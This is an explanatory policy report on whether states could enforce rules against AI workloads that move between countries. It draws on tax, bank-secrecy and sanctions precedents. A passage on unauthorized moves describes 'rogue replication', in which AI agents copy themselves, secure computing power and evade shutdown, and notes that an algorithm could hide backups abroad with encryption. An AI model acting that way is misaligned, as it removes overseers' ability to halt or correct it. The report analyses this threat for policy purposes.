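# How fast AI workloads can cross borders, and how fast international enforcement can follow

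## What is being compared, and why would speed matter?

A multinational company can choose, within limits, which country's law governs each part of its business. It may register in one country, borrow in another and book its profits in a third. Governments have spent decades limiting what companies gain from such choices, and large companies still pay taxes, answer lawsuits and obey orders in the countries where they operate. That history offers some reassurance about artificial intelligence, because if large numbers of AI systems one day ran with little human direction and moved between countries to avoid regulation, states would arguably face a familiar problem.

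People usually doubt this reassurance because states took years or decades to coordinate against tax avoidance and bank secrecy, while software can start running in another country within minutes or hours. But AI software can't run without chips, buildings and electricity, and these can't be sent over the internet.

### What moves when AI moves

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts them repeatedly against data. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and it needs far less equipment than training. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) to train,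 and that a single cluster of only a few can then run it. The weights of the leading openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

An AI copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, in any country with suitable chips. A working copy needs other software as well as the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as including the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software in which that code runs. A workload is a computing job together with the data and settings it needs. For an AI agent halfway through a task, that would include its record of the work done so far.

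Many workloads run on rented machines. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft group nearby data centers into cloud regions, and customers select a region as a single location. A customer can move a workload to another country, such as from a region in Virginia to one in Ireland, without anyone shipping a machine.

A company's legal address can also move, independently of its software and assets. In *Algorithmic Entities*, a law review article about companies that an algorithm controls with no human in charge, LoPucki (2018) distinguishes moving the algorithm, moving the assets and operations, and moving the company's registration. Moving an algorithm across a border is as easy as downloading a program, and moving a registration is nearly as easy. Of the eight jurisdictions outside the United States that LoPucki surveyed, six offered at least one way for a company to move its registration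 in or out without moving any assets, and only China and Japan offered none. Assets and operations are harder to move beyond a state's reach, because the state can seize whatever stays on its territory.

Jurisdiction is legal authority over a person, a thing or an activity. A state may write rules for conduct abroad, and its courts may judge that conduct, but its police and inspectors can ordinarily act in another state only with that state's consent. A law can therefore cover an AI copy in a foreign data center without giving officials a lawful way to go in and switch it off. Switching it off remotely may also be unlawful. Under the "pure sovereignty" position, cyber operations in other countries are unlawful in themselves, and according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, so many states now take this position that it looks like the emerging customary rule.

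### The corporate precedent as an argument

The corporate precedent is the argument that because multinational firms shop among jurisdictions and yet remain under state power, AI populations would too. In steps:

1. Firms that operate in several countries exploit the differences between those countries' laws.
2. States eventually respond, alone or together, by closing gaps or extending the reach of their rules.
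3. After the response, firms are still subject to states.
4. Populations of AI copies resemble firms in the ways that made the first three statements true.
5. AI populations would therefore exploit differences between jurisdictions and still remain subject to states.

The historical part of this argument is well supported. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models the interaction between governments and companies as a repeated game. A government regulates some conduct at home. A company then either complies or evades the rules by moving the activity to a more lenient country while still serving customers in the original one. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules beyond its borders. For example, Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense, and European readers could use the resulting service even though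 the scanning might have infringed copyright in Europe. In antitrust, American and European authorities at first pursued only violations on their own territory, but they extended their reach as cartels became international and began to prosecute any agreement that raised domestic prices, wherever the parties had made it.

Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, even among firms that sell digital products, partly because firms know how governments can respond. In their game, though, governments sometimes cannot fully block evasion and settle for some non-compliance. A company can also share its gains with a lenient host, as technology firms did with Ireland, which gives the host a reason to stay lenient. "Still subject to states" can therefore defensibly be read to mean that states can impose consequences serious enough to change what most firms do, not that firms always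 obey.

The argument is most open to challenge in its claim that AI populations resemble firms. Comparisons of companies with AI tend to focus on intelligence and motives. A forum post, *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, points out that people already live among entities with superhuman abilities, indefinite lifespans and goals at odds with everyone else's. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the resemblance only in a limited, collective sense. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* is more precise, stating that companies outperform individuals on work that can be divided well among many paid people, but otherwise perform at or below human level.

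Even if all of this is right, it doesn't settle whether the corporate precedent applies, because that depends on what a state can get hold of. A firm has buildings, stock, bank accounts, customers it wants to keep, and managers who want to avoid prison. An AI population resembles a firm in this respect to the extent that it depends on comparable things for long enough that a slow government can act.

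### Offshore finance and offshore AI

The same history can serve as a warning. Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar at the University at Albany and former state intelligence analyst, compared regulating AI with fighting money laundering and expected similar trouble. *Offshore* begins with an example of how people hide a corrupt fortune: a trust in Liechtenstein owns a shell company in Jersey, which controls more shell companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht in Sardinia and an apartment in Miami.

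In the AI version, a firm wants to generate election misinformation for a political party in a neighboring country, but its own country's rules would forbid the work. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm. It uses training data from a country with weak privacy law and a data center leased in Brazil. The profits go to Guernsey. Each country hosts one piece of the operation, and that piece may well be lawful there.

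Nussbaum then turns to shipping. Owners register a disproportionate share of the world's large ships under "flags of convenience" in a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, to escape stricter rules on safety, tax, sanctions and working conditions. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can do this with huge ships that anyone can track, the owners of digital systems should be even harder to constrain.

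The example supports a narrower point. An owner who changes a ship's flag changes which country's law governs its registration, but the ship still has to call at ports, where authorities can detain it. In LoPucki's terms, the entity has moved but the asset remains within reach. The same is true of the imagined misinformation business, since Brazilian authorities could enter its data center in Brazil if they had legal grounds and wanted to. Flags of convenience do show that being large and physical is not enough to bring a ship under strict rules, at least where several states profit from leaving it alone. AI's dependence on hardware therefore may not be enough to ensure that it is strictly regulated.

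The proposed enforcement measures come from finance: large technology companies would take on policing duties as banks have, joint task forces would investigate across borders, and journalists and whistleblowers would expose the worst abuses. Nussbaum concedes that they "may not work very well." Wealthy interests employ many lawyers, countries compete for investment, and the rules change much more slowly than the technology.

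This is an argument by analogy, without measurements of how fast either money or AI moves. Nussbaum describes both finance and AI as moving "more or less at the speed of electrons," which complicates the worry about speed. If that is right, states have already spent decades dealing with something that crosses borders almost instantly, and their record is direct evidence about AI. Scholars disagree about how encouraging that record is. Nussbaum sees illicit finance as a major problem with few signs of abating. Ku and Morriss, in *The "Not Seen" Effect of International Financial Centers*, see offshore centers as sources of useful legal innovation, which competition between jurisdictions encourages. On their account, much of what moves offshore is not moved there to escape anything.

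### Opposite conclusions from the same difference

The speed gap is the difference between the time states need to coordinate enforcement and the time software needs to move. The gap may mean that the corporate precedent does not hold for AI. A company that found a tax loophole still had its offices and customers when the new rule arrived years later, but AI copies might leave before an order took effect, and leave again when the next country acted. LoPucki's analysis supports this inference. Because legal entities can change their governing law so easily, he argues, rules against algorithm-controlled companies could not work until substantially all jurisdictions had adopted them, so enforcement would have to wait for the last significant holdout. He adds that an intelligent algorithm could keep backups in several countries and use encryption to avoid detection. But he assumes, for the sake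 of argument, that governments would fail to regulate algorithms directly, and he does not examine the technical contest between governments and algorithms.

The rival inference is that AI software can't move freely because it depends on hardware. A file of weights can reach a new country within an hour, but running it takes chips, which need a building, cooling and electricity, all on some state's territory. Lancieri and colleagues argue that, in general, evasion becomes expensive, sometimes prohibitively so, for a business that relies on large, indivisible physical assets. AI relies on such assets, and Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. Governments that want to attract AI companies face the same constraint. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, asks whether Austria, which hopes to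 draw leading AI laboratories to Europe, can make up for American computing capacity with legal stability alone.

Yet inference is less tied to hardware than training is, and running a few copies is less tied to it than running millions. A handful of GPUs is easy to rent or hide. Barnett also expects chips to spread more widely unless governments intervene. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much computing an AI population would need in order to matter, and how much computing is already in places the relevant states don't control.

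### Who moves the AI, and who objects

A company may move its own AI openly. Langdock, a German AI start-up, spent millions to move its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). Such a move changes the company's legal home, but the model may keep running on the same machines. It also leaves the old home state with a lot of leverage over the company, as the case of Manus shows.

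Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company. According to Gordon (2026) in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, the Chinese authorities objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and ordered the parties to undo the sale. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* reports that the regulator based its jurisdiction on the company's remaining connections to China. The founders were also in China, which had barred them from leaving.

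Singapore did not resist when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. One of its ministers said that the home country's government decides whether a technology company may leave, according to China Economic Review (2026). The United States may also tighten control over its own companies. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported in November that President Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centers abroad.

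A different problem arises when a state shelters AI that other states want stopped. The data center may be visible from orbit, but the host government refuses to act. Tax havens are the nearest corporate parallel, although they rarely face threats of force. Barnett suggests that diplomacy, economic pressure or threats of force might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but that chip tracking could become unworkable if those states held enough untracked hardware. States that foresee a ban might also stockpile chips.

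Finally, AI copies may move without anyone's permission. Someone might steal the weights and run them, or the AI might copy itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that a population outlives its original task and runs without anyone's authority. How hard such a population would be to stop depends heavily on where it runs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically if the systems are confined to data centers, but they are more pessimistic about many copies scattered over consumer machines or a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

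Legal registration would help only slightly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which every authorized copy has a registered link to a responsible person, but concedes that the scheme cannot stop someone from running an openly published model on hardware outside it. The scheme can, however, reduce what an unregistered copy obtains from registered ones. The corporate precedent is least useful here, since there may be no owner to fine and no manager to summon. If an AI population acquired money or a company, states would have more to seize.

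### Two clocks for the state

How long states take can mean the time to make rules or the time to apply them. The time to make rules runs from recognizing a problem to first applying an agreed rule, and includes study, negotiation, national legislation and whatever preparation the rule requires. The time to apply rules runs from a decision in a particular case to its effect, once the rules and institutions exist.

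The Manus case shows how much the measured time depends on where the count begins. On April 27, 2026, China ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the AI startup. In August, Manus was leaving Meta and resuming independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Counting from the order, the time to apply rules was about three and a half months. Counting from January, when the commerce ministry announced its investigation, according to The Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind US2 billion buy of AI startup Manus*, it was about seven months. Both figures leave out the years in which, as Gordon describes, Beijing built its legal tools in response to American sanctions, export controls and investment bans.

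Neither measurement includes the time it takes to notice that something has moved. That time was negligible for Manus because the company announced its own departure. No one announces copies that move without permission, so detecting them could take longer than everything that follows.

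## How long did it take states to act against tax avoidance and bank secrecy?

Governments first jointly called for action against harmful tax competition in 1996, and a global minimum tax first applied to companies at the end of 2023. Foreign governments were pressing Switzerland for the names of its banks' clients by the early 1920s, but Switzerland did not send such information abroad automatically until 2018. These waits of 27 and 94 years are far longer than the minutes software needs to cross a border, but they include years in which almost nothing happened as well as years of work. States can also act faster, as when the United States got client names out of a Swiss bank in under eight months.

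### From tax competition to a minimum tax

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, drafts tax standards but can't impose them. In May 1996 its members' ministers asked it for measures against "harmful tax competition", meaning secretive or preferential low-tax regimes that draw mobile business, such as finance, away from other countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Counteracting Harmful Tax Competition* (1998), issued on April 9, called on members to list their own harmful regimes within two years and remove the harmful features within five, though taxpayers already benefiting could continue to do so until the end of 2005. The recommendation was not legally binding, and Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained.

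The listing ran almost to schedule. In June 2000, after questionnaires and peer reviews, the OECD published *Towards Global Tax Co-operation*, which lists 47 potentially harmful tax regimes in member countries. It also named 35 tax havens and planned joint countermeasures from July 2001 against any that refused to reform. Then a new US administration persuaded the other members to narrow the project, which soon went dormant, according to the Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking*.

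Work on corporate tax picked up in 2013, when the G20 group of large economies asked the OECD to tackle profit shifting, in which multinationals book profits in low-tax countries where they do little business. That project ran until 2015. According to Bunn and Bray's *The Latest on the Global Tax Agreement*, governments began discussing the outline of the current reform in 2019, and more than 130 jurisdictions agreed to it in October 2021.

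The minimum rate is 15 percent and applies to groups with annual revenue above €750 million. A country where a group earns lightly taxed profits can collect the shortfall. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule", and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". A tax haven that holds out therefore gives up revenue without protecting the company. The Fair Tax Foundation lists Barbados, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the United Arab Emirates among the havens now introducing 15 percent taxes of their own. The minimum tax took a very long time to arrive, but its design largely avoids LoPucki's problem of waiting for the last holdout.

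The OECD published model rules in December 2021. Most EU countries had to apply the income inclusion rule from December 31, 2023, and the undertaxed profits rule a year later. Countries with few large groups could defer both for six years. By August 2025, 65 countries had drafted or passed legislation. The United States was not one of them, and President Trump threatened to retaliate against countries that taxed American companies under the rules.

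On January 5, 2026, about two years after the global minimum tax first applied, the OECD announced that 147 jurisdictions had agreed on a "side-by-side" package. It exempts US-based groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules for fiscal years starting on or after January 1, 2026. Milin and Georges point out in *The OECD's “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that these groups still owe the domestic minimum taxes of the countries where they operate. In their example of the exemption's effect, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules, it would owe another $15 in the second country. The American system pools foreign profits, so even at the same 15 percent rate the company would owe only $10 more. Governments will review the arrangement by 2029.

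How long this took depends on the starting point. The minimum rate was first applied 27 years and 7 months after the ministers' request of 1996, about 10 years after the G20's request in 2013, and less than 5 years after the outline of 2019. The longest count is the least fair, because officials in 2000 expressly denied that they wanted to dictate tax rates, and a minimum rate was a later remedy for a related problem.

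### From the Swiss secrecy law to automatic exchange

Swiss banks kept their clients' accounts secret by custom before Swiss law made it a crime to break that secrecy. *The Origins of the Swiss Banking Secrecy Law* (Guex, 2000) describes Swiss banks advertising their discretion in France before the First World War, as French taxes on the wealthy rose. After the war, France and Belgium tried to learn who held the accounts. The Swiss government discussed their requests in March 1924 and concluded that it could not grant them because banking was too important to the economy.

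On October 27, 1932, French officials searched the Paris offices of Basler Handelsbank, one of Switzerland's leading banks, and found documents that identified more than a thousand clients, among them senators, generals and bishops. Within a month France had frozen the bank's assets in the country, jailed two of its managers and asked Switzerland for judicial cooperation, which Switzerland refused. In February 1933 the Swiss government drafted a banking law with an article that made breaches of secrecy a criminal offense, punishable by up to six months in prison. Parliament passed the law in November 1934, and it took effect on March 1, 1935, according to Mondaq's *Federal Law Banks and Savings Banks*. Bankers wanted the secrecy article because of the French enforcement and because they feared leaks from new domestic inspections. Guex rejects the popular story that it was meant to protect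 Jewish savers from the Nazis.

Foreign tax authorities made little progress against that law until the United States prosecuted UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, in 2008 and 2009. In March 2010 the United States went further with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which requires foreign banks to report their American clients or lose 30 percent of the payments they receive from US sources. Banks that needed access to the American market lobbied their own governments to lift secrecy. Once Switzerland was reporting accounts to the United States, it had no principled reason to refuse to do the same for its neighbors.

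On October 29, 2014, 51 governments signed an agreement in Berlin to exchange account information automatically, using a common standard the OECD had approved that year. International Tax Review's *Switzerland and Australia commit to automatic exchange of tax information* reports almost 100 states, counting both those that signed that day and those that committed to start in 2017 or 2018. Swiss banks began collecting the data in January 2017, and Switzerland made its first exchange at the end of September 2018. It covered around 2 million accounts, according to the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *First exchange of information on around 2 million financial accounts* (2018).

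Even then, Switzerland withheld data from Australia and France because of technical delays on their side, and from Cyprus and Romania because they did not meet the confidentiality requirements, according to *Those Secret Swiss Bank Accounts Are Not So Secret Anymore* (Meyer, 2018). Bank secrecy within Switzerland did not change.

| Stage | Corporate minimum tax | Swiss bank secrecy |
|---|---|---|
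| Recognition | May 1996 to April 1998: 1 year 11 months | March 1924 to June 2008: 84 years |
| Negotiation | April 1998 to October 2021: 23 years 6 months | June 2008 to October 2014: 6 years 4 months |
| Legislation and preparation | October 2021 to December 2023: 2 years 2 months | October 2014 to January 2017: 2 years 2 months |
| First application | From December 31, 2023 | January 2017 to September 2018: 1 year 9 months |

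The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of judgment, especially for secrecy, where foreign governments recognized the problem long before Switzerland would discuss it. The legislative stage is easier to date and took a little over two years in both columns. Switzerland also needed about two years to strengthen secrecy, from the first draft in February 1933 to when the law took effect. These are only three cases, and in 2014 the governments had picked their starting dates in advance. Still, the legislative stages differ in length by a few months and the earlier stages by decades, so slow parliaments can't account for most of the delay.

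### Apple's Irish tax rulings

The Apple case is about how long it takes to apply existing rules, since EU law already restricted the aid that member states could give to companies. In 1991 Ireland approved a method for calculating the taxable profits of two Apple companies in Ireland, and in 2007 it issued a second ruling. The companies were registered in Ireland but were not tax residents there. They held licenses to use Apple's intellectual property and earned large profits from sales outside the United States. The rulings let them exclude the license profits from their Irish tax base, essentially because their head offices were outside Ireland and Apple made decisions about the licenses in the United States.

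On August 30, 2016, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided that this amounted to unlawful state aid from 1991 to 2014 and ordered Ireland to recover it. The Commission estimated the benefit at €13 billion. The EU's General Court annulled the decision on July 15, 2020, and the Court of Justice reinstated it on September 10, 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Tax rulings*, 2024).

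The start of the investigation is less certain. The Commission's case number dates the formal procedure to 2014, which fits the ten years given in a European Parliament briefing, *State aid assessment* (2025). The accounting network RSM puts the start of the investigation in 2013, before the formal procedure. Taking 2014, the 33 years between the first ruling and the final judgment divide as follows:

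- About 23 years passed before the Commission opened a formal case.
- The investigation took about 2 years.
- The General Court annulled the decision after 3 years and 10 months.
- The appeal to the Court of Justice took another 4 years and 2 months.

Litigation therefore took about a quarter of the total time. Most of the time passed before any European authority had formally challenged the arrangement. Enforcement this slow can work only if the taxpayer is still there decades later. The money was still within reach in this case because the order went back to 1991 and Apple still had companies in Ireland, and plenty of money, when the final judgment came.

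Changing a structure on paper takes far less time. In 2000, UBS promised the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it would report the income of American clients who held US securities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, UBS staff got round this promise by helping clients open new accounts in the names of nominees or sham companies and moving the assets into them. Each client's change required some forms and a transfer within the bank, which presumably took days or weeks. Neither the clients nor the bank moved. Reorganizing a real business can be harder, as Langdock's costly move showed.

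### Procedure, or states that liked the old rules?

For corporate tax, unavoidable procedure took up at most roughly 12 of the 27 and a half years. This estimate treats every period of visible work as unavoidable: the four years from the ministers' request to the lists of June 2000, the profit-shifting project of 2013 to 2015, and everything from 2019 to the end of 2023. Even 12 years is an overestimate, because negotiators spent some of that time bargaining over their own countries' advantages. The other 15 or so years fall mostly between 2000 and 2013.

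Many of the governments writing the rules benefited from what they were trying to abolish. The June 2000 list of 47 regimes included some in Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Ireland later went to court to avoid collecting the €13 billion from Apple, presumably because it thought its appeal to multinationals was worth more.

The clearest break was in US policy. On June 26, 2000, Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers called the identification of tax havens and potentially harmful regimes "a crucial step", according to USINFO's *Treasury's Summers on OECD Harmful Tax Competition Report* (2000). Less than eight months later, his successor, Paul O'Neill, announced that the new administration was reviewing the OECD project. By July 2001, the project's members had agreed to drop one of the tests for uncooperative havens, give havens four more months to make commitments,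 and postpone countermeasures from July 2001 to April 2003 at the earliest.

In *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, O'Neill defended these changes on the grounds that tax competition made governments more efficient and that countries had no business interfering in each other's tax systems. He also made a fair point that small jurisdictions outside the OECD faced countermeasures nearly two years before OECD members with similar practices. Some of the delay came from governments that wanted to keep an advantage, and some from real disagreement about whether low taxes were a problem.

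O'Neill also mentioned that some financial centers would not agree to share information with the United States unless competing centers did too, because they feared losing clients to those competitors. A haven that was willing to reform could therefore still wait for years.

Voting rules can also let one country delay all the others to protect its own interests. EU tax decisions require unanimity, and between 2009 and 2012 Austria and Luxembourg used their vetoes six times to keep their exemption from automatic exchange of information. Under majority voting, the two governments' objections would not have been enough to block the change.

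Negotiations moved quickly once a powerful government shifted toward support. In early 2021, after discussions had stalled, the Biden administration endorsed a global minimum tax rate of 21 percent. By July 1, 130 countries had backed a minimum of 15 percent. The technical groundwork already existed, so those few months don't show how long it takes to design a new tax, but they do suggest that negotiators had been waiting for US support more than for further study.

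### What the United States did to UBS

In June 2008 a former UBS banker, Bradley Birkenfeld, pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade tax. On June 30, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS*, the IRS began a "John Doe" summons, a demand for records about people it can't yet name. Seven and a half months later, on February 18, 2009, UBS settled the criminal case. It agreed to pay $780 million and, on an order from the Swiss regulator, to hand over the identities of some clients at once. UBS handed over data on some 250 accounts, according to Deccan Herald's *US files for disclosure of 4,500 Swiss accounts*.

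The larger group, the 52,000 account holders covered by the summons, took longer. Switzerland told the court in Miami that Swiss law forbade UBS to comply. The two governments settled on August 19, 2009, agreeing that the United States would request information on about 4,450 accounts under the existing tax treaty and that Switzerland would process the request within a year. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *UBS*, the Swiss tax authority planned a team of about 30 specialists from an audit firm and about 40 government lawyers and tax experts. The team would have 90 days to decide the first 500 cases and 360 days to decide all of them.

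On January 21, 2010, a Swiss court put the plan at risk by siding with an account holder who wanted to stop the disclosure, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*. The government renegotiated the agreement by March 31, and parliament approved it that summer. In July the court rejected the next client's complaint. Officials had examined all the accounts by the end of August. By mid-November they had delivered about 4,000 files, and the IRS withdrew its summons on November 15, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Switzerland and the United States* (2010).

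The case took 28 and a half months from summons to withdrawal, including a court defeat, a renegotiation and a parliamentary vote. The same country had refused foreign tax authorities for most of a century, but its procedures were quite fast once its government wanted an outcome and assigned 70 people to the work.

Emmenegger (2017), in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters*, argues that the United States had leverage because Swiss banks depended on access to the American financial market and Switzerland depended on its largest banks, so a threat to indict UBS put pressure on the whole country. The financial crisis made the threat worse. In 1932, France had seized documents, frozen assets and made arrests, but it could not shut Swiss banks out of anything they needed to survive. The French government behind these measures also fell within two months.

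Still, the case is a weaker counterexample than its dates suggest. American prosecutors applied an existing conspiracy law and an existing treaty, so they did not have to make a new rule. The fair comparison is with the 10 years of the Apple procedure rather than the 27 years of the minimum tax. The count also starts late, since UBS made its promise to the IRS in 2000 and the evasion went on for years before the summons.

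Reuter, Überbacher and Scherer (2025), in *Regulatory Territory and General Deterrence Across Borders*, studied 93 Swiss banks with American clients, none of which complied with US law before 2008. After the UBS prosecution, 42 decided to comply and 51 did not. Many banks believed they were outside US jurisdiction, although nobody doubted that the United States could cut a bank off from the dollar system. Most of the holdouts gave in only after the United States pursued Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest bank, in 2011. *The U.S. Tax Program for Swiss banks* dates the joint program for the remaining banks to August 2013, five years after the UBS summons. So a powerful state needed months to make one large bank give in and about five years to deal with an industry of fewer than a hundred banks, all of them licensed and with known addresses.

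The United States never joined the common reporting standard. American banks, unlike those in participating countries, don't have to identify the foreigner behind a trust. Between 2014 and 2017, deposits from the EU and other OECD countries grew by 9 percent in the United States and fell by an average of 14 percent in a group of former secrecy havens that included Guernsey, Hong Kong and Jersey.

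## How fast do sanctions take effect, and how fast are they evaded?

UBS handed over its clients' names because it could not do without the American market. Governments use the same leverage more routinely through sanctions, which forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction to deal with a named target. Once a government issues the order, a freeze can take effect within hours because the banks holding the target's money must carry it out. Governments have taken anywhere from three days to several years to agree on the order. Some targets have opened replacement businesses within two weeks, though doing so had drawbacks.

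### Five years to cut off Iran's banks

The United Nations Security Council can order every member state to impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order. On July 31, 2006, the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Iran continued, and on December 23 the Council voted unanimously for its first sanctions on the country, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). The sanctions banned trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and froze the assets of listed people and organizations. Russia's representative described the consultations as long and difficult, and China's stressed that the measures were limited and reversible.

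The law firm Covington (2025) lists four further resolutions between 2007 and 2010. Over the same period, Stuart Levey, a US Treasury official, visited European banks and quietly told them which of their accounts were linked to the Iranian government. European governments hated this, but no bank wanted trouble with the Treasury, according to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022). The EU added its own sanctions from 2010, according to the European Parliament's *International sanctions on Iran* (2025).

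On March 15, 2012, EU member states banned financial messaging services for Iranian banks under EU sanctions. They used a written procedure, which doesn't require ministers to meet, according to the Council of the EU's *Council elaborates EU sanctions against Iran* (2012). The ban applied to SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT announced the same day that it would disconnect the banks at 16:00 GMT on March 17 (Swift, 2012). The cutoff affected about 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). SWIFT served more than 10,000 institutions in 210 countries, but because it was a Belgian company, the EU could have the banks disconnected by changing its own law.

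The disconnection came five years and almost three months after the first UN sanctions, and it took effect two days after the final decision. Governments spent those years escalating in steps, offering each time to lift the sanctions if Iran suspended enrichment, rather than arranging a disconnection. The delay was partly strategy and partly disagreement about how hard to push.

Governments had needed years to negotiate these sanctions, but they later brought them back in 32 days. Under a 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the EU lifted its economic and financial measures on January 16, 2016, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the vote was on continuing relief, a permanent member could not use its veto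 to stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this procedure on August 28, 2025. The UN sanctions took effect again on September 27, and the EU began restoring its own on September 29, according to Mondaq.

### Russia's reserves, day by day

A central bank's reserves are mostly foreign money and securities, which it can sell to support its own currency or to pay for imports. In early 2022 Russia's were worth about $630 billion. Western governments blocked its access to a large part of them within four days of the invasion of Ukraine:

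- On Thursday, February 24, a few hours after the invasion began, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written plan for punishing the Russian central bank. Canada's prime minister raised it with the G7 leaders that day, and Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, pushed the idea at an EU summit that night.
- On Friday, February 25, the talks continued. The Financial Times describes the eventual deal as the product of 72 hours of intensive diplomacy.
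- On Saturday, February 26, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spent the day on the telephone while US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen was still checking the details. Draghi settled them with Yellen directly. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022), the Commission and six governments committed themselves to act "within the coming days".
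- On Sunday, February 27, British officials worked to finish their measures before the London markets opened at 7 a.m. the next day. The EU adopted its restrictions that night.
- On Monday, February 28, the United States banned Americans from any transaction with the Russian central bank, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia and Imposes Sanctions* (2022).

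Russia had already begun selling reserves on February 24, Fortune (2022) reported, and an EU official told the Financial Times that Moscow seemed to be placing orders to move money. Governments had to have the ban ready by Monday morning so that banks would not process those trades. They had two days to prepare it because the main currency markets were closed over the weekend. Computing jobs can move on weekends too, so officials trying to stop them would not have that time.

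Both the United States and the EU used sanctions regimes that already existed. The American ban was a new directive under a 2021 executive order. The EU added three paragraphs on Russia's central bank to a decision it had made in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, according to *Sanctions Package III of 28 February* from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. Banks also already had staff and software for checking transactions against sanctions lists.

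Officials had also been planning since November 2021, when Western intelligence saw Russian forces gathering at the border. Senior American officials spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its member states. The plans focused on which banks to remove from SWIFT, and the central bank was not a priority. The planning therefore helped mainly by familiarizing officials with each other and the legal options, rather than by preparing the measure against the central bank. Levey also credits the earlier campaign against Iran, in which officials were "using machetes to cut down the path step by step".

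Most importantly, much of Russia's central bank reserves was held where the sanctioning governments could block it. A Russian official could have ordered a transfer in seconds, but Russia would still have needed a buyer for its securities and a bank willing to take its deposits. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy US Treasury secretary, said that Russia could not switch to another convertible currency because the issuers of the main ones had joined the sanctions. Exante Data's *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves* estimated that the United States and the EU had blocked about half of the reserves, while a research group cited by the Financial Times put the share at around two-thirds. About $130 billion of the reserves was gold stored in Russia, which foreign governments could not freeze.

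The four days were mostly spent applying existing rules, with a little rule-making partway through. The process took more than three months if counted from the start of planning, and seven and a half years if counted from the EU's original decision. The freeze also affected the reserves much faster than it affected Russia's conduct. The ruble regained much of its lost value within five weeks, and the war continued.

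Governments delayed some measures deliberately. Two other American directives of February 24, one on foreign banks' accounts and one on new debt and equity, took effect only on March 26, according to the Federal Register (2022). Such a delay gives other businesses time to wind down their dealings, and it makes sense when the target can't use the time to escape. The wait between an order and its effect therefore doesn't always measure how fast a state can act.

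The EU also had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so one government could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended, using a legal basis that did not require unanimity.

### What "without delay" means

Most freezes are more routine than the Russian case, which had the attention of heads of government. A UN committee adds a name to a list, and banks around the world are supposed to block that person's money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to do this "without delay". In its glossary, FATF defines the phrase as ideally within hours of the UN listing, and says to interpret it in light of the need to stop the money from being moved out of reach. Some countries have set a specific limit, such as 24 hours in the United Arab Emirates.

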